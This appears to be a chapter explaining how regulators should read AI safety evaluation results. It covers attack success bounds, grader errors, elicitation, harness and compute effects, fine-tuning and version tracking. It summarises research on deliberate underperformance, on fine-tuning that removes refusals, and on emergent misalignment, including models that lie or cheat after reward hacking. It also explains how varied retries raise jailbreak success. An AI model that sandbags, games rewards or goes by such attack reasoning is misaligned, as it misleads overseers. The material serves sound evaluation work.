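Safeguard tests often end with no successful attacks. Suppose testers make 20 attempts to get a dangerous answer from the released version of M, and all 20 fail. The normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0% for the attack success rate, which wrongly implies that the safeguards can never fail.

A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be before 20 failures in a row became surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

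$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% per attempt, and someone who can keep trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The 14% figure is a one-sided 95% bound, which is suitable when only a high rate would be worrying. The upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval would be about 17%, so the submission should specify the type of bound. To bring the one-sided bound below 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts without a success.

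The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what attackers would do. Twenty versions of the same trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 20, and a skilled attacker would look for a different trick.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's errors can shift a score even on a large test. Suppose the released version of M answers 1,000 laboratory questions with its safeguards on and gets 59 right, about 6%. The grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones.

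| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Rejected by the grader | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The reported score is 10%, and nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. The grader rarely accepts a wrong answer, but there are so many wrong answers that the mistakes add up.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a method from 1978. Let *θ* be the true rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed rate *p* combines correct and mistaken acceptances:

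$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, which gives the true rate of about 6%.

The same grader would understate a high score. If M's true rate were 83%, the measured rate would be about 76%, and M would appear under the threshold. With these error rates, the grader overstates any true rate below one third and understates any above it.

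Developers have to estimate the error rates by having people re-mark some answers, and those estimates are uncertain too. For M's original grader, the biologist's check of 50 answers again gives a corrected rate of about 81%. But Lee and colleagues' interval, which allows for uncertainty in both the error rates and the test, is about 63% to 93%. Most of the extra width comes from having so few re-marked answers, of which only nine were wrong.

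That interval is only approximate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction by assuming that the re-marked answers are separate from the test, but the biologist re-marked M's own test answers. Since there are only 100 answers, it would be better for the developer to have people mark them all.

The correction is also risky when a grader is weak or its error rates vary from model to model. If *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> is close to 1, the grader can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the correction divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two models can bias the comparison if the grader treats their answers differently. M's developer should therefore not assume that error rates measured on an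 older model still apply to M.

A different grader might also have given a different score. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating, and the judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Adding more questions would not remove the uncertainty from the choice of judge. In his safety test and a test of political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for such choices. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts would roughly halve the standard error of the safety test, at nine times the cost. Averaging several judges does not correct a mistake they all make, so the developer would still need human ratings.

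### Reliability across runs

Two models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. Suppose two models each average 83% over many runs of M's test. One always gets the same 17 questions wrong, while the other has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, argues that evaluators should report this difference. Developers can investigate a fixed set of failures, but they cannot predict when the second model will fail. The second model may be more worrying for misuse, because an attacker who gets a wrong answer can ask again.

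The research behind the comment is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure how consistently a model succeeds or fails with

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs in which the model completes task *t*. A task adds 1 to the sum if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the model with 17 fixed failures would score 1 and the other about 0.44. With only five runs per question, the second model would score about 0.55 on average, because a short series of runs makes a model look more consistent than it is.

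Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with 165 tasks for a general assistant and the other with 26 customer-service tasks. Models that could complete a task often did not complete it on every run. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning.

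The comment to NIST was based on an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. Readers later found a mistake in how a preprint had calculated consistency, but consistency is still only modest in the published version. The study used two benchmarks with one harness for each, which is a narrow basis for claims about AI agents in general. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective.

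Consistency is also different from safety, since a model that gave a dangerous answer every time would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a model that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The comment recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, along with the average and the variation between runs.

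M answered each question only once, so its results cannot show whether its 17 failures came from fixed gaps in its knowledge or from bad luck. Four more runs would cost little, and the AI Office could ask for them before deciding how reassuring those failures are.

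## Results that change with prompts, tools and computing effort

Repeated runs would show how consistent M's answers are under one set of conditions, but its score may change under others. A reworded prompt, a search tool or more computation can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so M has many possible scores on the same 100 questions.

The score a regulator needs depends on her question. To learn how well M will perform for ordinary customers, she needs its score at the settings the developer ships. To learn how much M could help an attacker, she needs the best score a capable attacker could get, because attackers choose their own prompts and tools. To compare M with a rival model, she needs both tested in the same way, even if neither gets its best possible score.

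### The two matching rules in the Code of Practice

**Elicitation** is the systematic effort to bring out a model's full abilities through prompting, tools, computing effort or fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 of the European Code requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where a weak test misses abilities the model has, and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

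The appendix then sets two minimum requirements. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario under study. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its software and tools. To identify that context, developers look at the products they plan or are considering for the model. They also look at products they know use similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model.

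The novice in M's risk scenario could buy a subscription, turn on web search and reword a question many times, but probably could not build custom software around M. Attackers differ in their technical skill, computing resources, and expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. M's developer should say which attacker it tried to match, since a test that matches a lone novice may understate what a well-funded group could get from M.

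The second rule could require a different test. If the developer plans to sell M as part of a laboratory assistant that searches scientific papers, it has to test M with that search tool, even if the attacker in its scenario would not have one.

Elicitation takes time and money. Under the Code, evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The Code also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length of time for most risks and evaluation methods.

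### How much the wording matters

Older models could be very sensitive to a prompt's format. *EvalSafetyGap* describes tests of GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, in which changing only the format shifted accuracy by a median of 6.4 points and by as much as 56.

Average scores have since become steadier, but results on individual questions still vary a lot. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions about facts and mathematics, after checking that each rewording kept its meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the model's most common result across the wordings differed from its result on the original. Most of the models were small or are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for the newest ones.

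In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more than 20 models and six benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the median model answered 37% of questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. On one factual test, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B disagreed about 7% of the time when the same question was repeated and 17% of the time when it was reworded. Running M four more times with the same prompt could therefore make its answers look more consistent than users would find them.

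Prompt wording still affects recent models' scores. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how structurally novel models' outputs are, gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 5.16 with its usual prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. Each wording had only ten responses, so chance explains some of the difference. The models' ranking also changed with the wording. Across 15 pairs of wordings, the median correlation between model rankings was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.58.

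An evaluator who tries several prompt wordings should report the average score and the range. The average describes what customers can expect, but an attacker with time to experiment will get closer to the top of the range.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Its maker, the non-profit ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

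ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
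| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses and levels of reasoning effort. The harness accounts for nearly all of the gap, because the adapter still scored 98.6% at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so spending more does not guarantee better elicitation.

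OpenAI had already found the likely cause. In July, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games, although it had done well at commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the model's failed attempts and saw that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long enough. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

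Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own features. OpenAI uses those features in ChatGPT and its coding product, so a regulator assessing typical use or misuse would learn more from the adapter result. If a submission gave 62.7% without naming the harness, the regulator could mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model.

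### How scores rise with the computing budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, raised these limits well above their usual levels. They tested six models on five benchmarks, let each model submit up to 999 answers per task, and counted the best one.

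| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
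| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when evaluators told them whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points without that feedback. An attacker who has nobody to check the answers should expect a gain closer to 8.3 points.

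Larger token budgets have clearly improved models' results on hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. In AISI's later *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of tasks in its hacking suite needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14. This horizon is based on an 80% success rate, so it is not comparable with METR's 50% figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

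A low token limit affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. A model that fails a long task may simply have run out of tokens. Newer models also make better use of high limits. For models released over the past year, progress on the hacking tasks looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tests every new model with the same low limit could therefore miss much of the improvement.

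AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve with

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where *B* is the largest budget and *y* is the score at a given budget. The result is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the recent trend continued. They treat a slope below one point as weak growth. On a test as small as M's, one more correct answer after the last doubling already gives a slope of about 3.3 points, so the developer would need more questions, or several doublings without a gain, to show that the curve had levelled off.

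A curve that plots results against spending on computing can also show what different attackers could achieve. The low end applies to someone with little money, and the high end to a well-funded group. Because computing gets cheaper, people with less money may later be able to afford a result that only the group could afford this year.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

The formula for the chance of a low score on at least one of several question sets also applies to attacks. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If the released version of M gives a dangerous answer on 5% of attempts, an attacker has about a 64% chance of getting at least one in 20 independent attempts. If 20 attempts produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate,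 another 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the 5% is an average over requests that differ. Faghih and colleagues calculate the chance for each question separately and then take the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right],$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of success on question *i* and *n* is the number of questions. If half of the dangerous requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 5%, but the chance of success within 20 attempts falls to about 44%. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, extra attempts do not help at all.

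Attempts on a single request may also depend on each other, as when a tester repeats one trick. A person who changes approach after each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Faghih and colleagues found that sampling five wordings once each, rather than one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. A developer that only resamples one prompt is therefore likely to underestimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

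The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether the code works, but a novice with 20 explanations for a dead culture would have to test them in the lab, perhaps for days each. Counting M as successful on a troubleshooting question when at least one of 20 attempts is correct would therefore exaggerate the help a novice gets, unless M could also indicate which explanation to trust.

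Customers often need every attempt to work. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p<sup>k</sup>*. A model with an 83% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 39% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two models. Faghih and colleagues examined 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores. In about half of the pairs, the model more likely to succeed on at least one of five prompt wordings was less likely to succeed on all five.

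### Elicitation step by step

M scored 83 with very little elicitation. The developer had tried four prompts and given M no tools. The AAIMES Network's July 2026 document describes a more thorough method, in which evaluators change the test a little at a time and measure the effect.

The AAIMES Network suggests first dividing the questions into three sets that do not overlap: an exploratory set of two to five questions for informal trials, a tuning set of about 70% to 80% for comparing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20% to 30% for the final result. It adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. If M's developer kept back only 30 of its 100 questions and M got 27 right, the interval would be 74% to 97%, which includes the 80% threshold. The developer therefore pays for 60 new practice questions and keeps all 100 originals for the final test.

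The evaluators then read M's failures on the practice questions and sort them by cause. A model may have misunderstood the instructions, used a format the grader couldn't read, or refused in a way that was easy to miss. Each cause suggests a remedy. AISI's options include prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other.

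The team makes one change at a time and logs each one, including those that fail. Before starting, it should also set a rule for when to stop. M's developer decides to stop after three changes in a row fail to beat the highest practice score so far. The log entries below are invented.

| Change | Reason | Correct, of 60 practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point, with the settings that gave 83 | 49 |
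| Ask M to list possible causes before choosing | M often settled on the first plausible cause | 51 |
| Add a search tool for scientific papers | M lacked details about particular kits | 54 |
| Raise the limit on M's working tenfold | Some answers stopped short | 55 |
| Have a second copy of M criticise the answer | M overlooked contradictions | 55 |
| Show M three worked examples | M's answers varied in form | 54 |
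| Take the most common of five answers | Some failures looked like bad luck | 55 |

The developer keeps the first three changes and runs the 100 original questions once. The staff who did the tuning must not have read M's earlier answers to those questions, or they could have designed the changes around its 17 failures.

M now gets 90 right. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 94%, entirely above the threshold of 80%, so chance variation in the questions is no longer a plausible reason to think M's true level is below it. M's search tool also makes the comparison with the baseline experts fairer, because they had internet search. M now leads them by 16 points, with an interval of about 7 to 25.

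With the search tool, M might find some answers in published guides. Those answers should count when measuring how much M helps an attacker, who could also let it search, but not when measuring how well M reasons.

### How under-elicitation and overfitting show in the record

A developer tends to notice under-elicitation when a low score is embarrassing. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why Sol did badly at puzzle games. M's developer would have less reason to investigate a low score on dangerous biology, since it could then release M sooner. A regulator should therefore look for signs of under-elicitation even when the developer reports none.

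A score may understate what a model can do if the log records only a few changes to the test setup, especially if the last one still brought a large gain. The same is true if the score was still rising at the largest computing budget, or if the transcripts show that the model ran out of space, misread the format or refused. The AAIMES Network also advises checking early results against published scores for the same model, because a fault in how a company hosts a model can make it perform worse without causing an obvious error.

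**Overfitting** is the opposite mistake, in which evaluators adapt the prompts so closely to the practice questions that the gains do not carry over to new ones. Part of the apparent gain may also be luck. Suppose each of the developer's original four prompts had an 83% chance of producing a correct answer. If their results on the 20 practice questions varied independently, the best of the four would score about 91% on average.

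A practice score well above the final score is a sign of overfitting. M got 55 of 60 practice questions right (92%) and scored 90% on the final test, so there is little sign of it here. If the final score had been 80%, the regulator would have reason to think that most of the improvement on the practice questions came from luck or overfitting. She could not have seen this gap if the developer had tuned and tested M on the same questions.

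### What to submit

A submission should give the default result, the best-elicited result, a curve of scores against effort, and an account of the elicitation work.

The default result is the score at the settings customers get, with safeguards on. M's score of 83 is not a default result, because it came from a version retrained to remove refusals. The developer still has to test the released version and report the score to the AI Office. The score of 90 is the best-elicited result so far, and the developer should report the 83 beside it to show how much the elicitation added.

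For the curve, M's developer could run the final configuration at several limits on the length of M's working:

| Limit per question | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,500 words | 86 |
| 7,500 words | 89 |
| 15,000 words | 90 |
| 30,000 words | 90 |

These numbers are also invented. The last doubling added nothing, which suggests that more work of the same kind would not help much, though a better tool or a more skilled team might.

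The developer should state who did the work, how long they took, what computing they used and when they decided to stop. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends publishing the order of the questions, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results. If reasonable changes to the test reverse a ranking of models, the developer should report that the ranking depends on the test conditions.

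Developers have disclosed very different amounts about elicitation. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the published reports of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some elicitation. The institute found no mention of it for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done elicitation without publishing it, and the comparison predates the Commission's enforcement powers.

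Even the three fuller reports were hard to compare. Anthropic reported success within five attempts on a virology test and OpenAI within 12 on hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI said it used special training, harnesses and prompts where relevant, but did not say in which evaluations.

M's developer could write that two engineers and a biologist spent ten working days on elicitation, tried six changes and stopped according to a rule they had set in advance. A regulator who thinks an attacker would have more time or skill than this team could ask for further elicitation before relying on the figure of 90 as an estimate of M's best performance.

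## Results that change when the model is fine-tuned or updated

The changes that raised M's score from 83 to 90 did not alter the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the new version may behave differently on any test.

A developer might fine-tune M to make it better at laboratory work, and a customer might fine-tune it to follow a house style. Either could accidentally weaken M's refusals. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning models from five families on four ordinary tasks raised the average success rate of attacks on their safeguards from 32.21% to 39.91%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time after models were fine-tuned on only 100 harmless examples, even when the researchers had picked the examples expected to do the least damage.

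Such figures depend on how evaluators measure safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts, and that automated graders judged these answers unreliably. A different benchmark or grader could reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning reduced safety. A developer that reports no loss of safety should name the benchmark and grader it used, and have people read some of the answers.

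### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour on unrelated subjects.

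In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same subjects did not cause it. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the coding experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

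| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on the secure code alone lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 5 to 11 points. None of the four models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge after fine-tuning on the insecure code, so a developer that checked an update only with capability tests could have missed the change.

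The effect of fine-tuning on misalignment is hard to predict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions, which is a reason to report results for each question as well as the average.

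Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But a repaired model may still give misaligned answers to prompts that differ from the standard test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompt asked for the answer in the form of computer code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

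Training on helpful conversations afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After training on 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the code-like prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, but Anthropic has reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training went on to misbehave more widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at AISI in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and published their code and models for others to check.

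After fine-tuning M, the developer should include test prompts that resemble the new training data. It should also test M as an agent. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a model that looked aligned in chat after further safety training but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks.

Reading the training data can't replace these tests. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took number sequences generated by a misaligned model, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and then trained another model on the sequences. The training could still pass on the misalignment.

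### Open weights and the worst case

A company that runs M on its own computers can decide who may fine-tune it and can withdraw a bad version. If the company publishes M's weights, anyone can download them and train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the copies. Testing the released version then shows only how M behaves until someone changes it, so the developer also has to test how M could behave after others modify it.

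OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at biology and hacking.

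The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill closest to M's test, despite extra training aimed at that skill. Hacking scores hardly improved, partly because the released model had never refused those tasks.

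OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, and OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

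Tests by SecureBio were a little less reassuring, placing the fine-tuned model about level with o3 on average and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the worst case because their training sets were small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

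A more basic objection to the comparison is that if every developer may release a model slightly more capable than the last open one, a series of small increases could lead to a model that no regulator would have accepted in a single jump. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Later research has also complicated OpenAI's finding that roughly halving the amount of some biology data in training had little apparent effect on what the model could do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered dangerous biology more thoroughly from the training data of much smaller models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material. A developer may therefore be able to make the worst case less severe before release, but results from small models may not hold for large ones.

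### Which version a result describes

Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card reports results for the released one, and they warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable. For M, the record should identify the tested version by:

- its version number and date, and a cryptographic hash of its weights;
- the version it came from, and any training since then;
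- its system prompt, filters and other safeguards;
- the exact version behind any general name, such as "M-latest", on the day of the test.

The hash is not enough by itself, because a new filter or system prompt can change results without altering it.

Testing only the mildest version of a model does not exempt its other versions from scrutiny. In the Code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. When the Code compares two models, however, "model" means a single version.

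*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that safety claims apply only to one specific release, and that anyone who fine-tunes it must evaluate it again. That is a sensible default for fine-tuning, but it would be wasteful to repeat every test after every small change. The Code lets developers reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For M, a reasonable division might be:

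| Change to M | Results likely to carry over | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger output filter | Capability without safeguards | Safeguards; default score |
| New system prompt | Best-elicited capability | Refusals; propensities; default score |
| Compressed weights, to cut running costs | Most, if a comparison supports it | A sample of every kind |
| Fine-tuning on laboratory material | Very few | Capability, propensities and safeguards |

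To justify carrying a result over, the developer should list what changed, explain why the change should not affect the result, and run both versions on the same questions. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough. Suppose the original version of M answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and a compressed version answers 84, with six questions that only the compressed version gets right and five that only the original does. The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to +7.5 points, so M may have improved by seven points. The developer should decide beforehand how large a rise it could tolerate. If that limit were three points and the versions disagreed on the same share of questions, the developer would need about 470 questions to rule out a larger rise, even if the measured difference were zero.

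### The "similarly safe or safer" test

To carry a safety judgement from one model to another under the Code, a developer first needs a **safe reference model**. This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

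The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
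3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors. A model that passes does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If it passes for every identified risk, the developer does not have to update its report every six months.

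The second condition covers only capability, but Costa and Vicente's results show that a model's behaviour can deteriorate while its knowledge scores stay the same. The third condition should cover this, but a developer that has not tested a fine-tuned version's propensities may truthfully say that it knows of no difference. Given the published research, the AI Office could reply that fine-tuning is a reasonable ground for concern until the developer has done those tests.

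### When someone else modifies the model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further training by a model's own developer is part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the computing power used for the original, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

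Fine-tuning rarely uses enough computing power to make a company a provider. Suppose M has 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. The company would need more than 500,000 times as much to become a provider. This threshold exempts thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's risk has changed, since a few thousand examples were enough to cause emergent misalignment. Most of those who modify M will never file a Model Report, so M's developer has to consider what changes they might make.

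### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. The measure's examples are:

- one of the conditions the developer had named in advance has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power;
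- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new developments cast doubt on the old tests, or better tests have become available.

M's report can go out of date even if M doesn't change. For example, if AISI showed that the kind of test used on M needs much larger token budgets, the developer might have to test again.

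After learning of the problem, the developer normally has a "reasonable amount of time", which the measure does not define. But if the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish both a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The AI Office may not get the report until five business days after the developer confirms it, so customers could already be using the new version by then.

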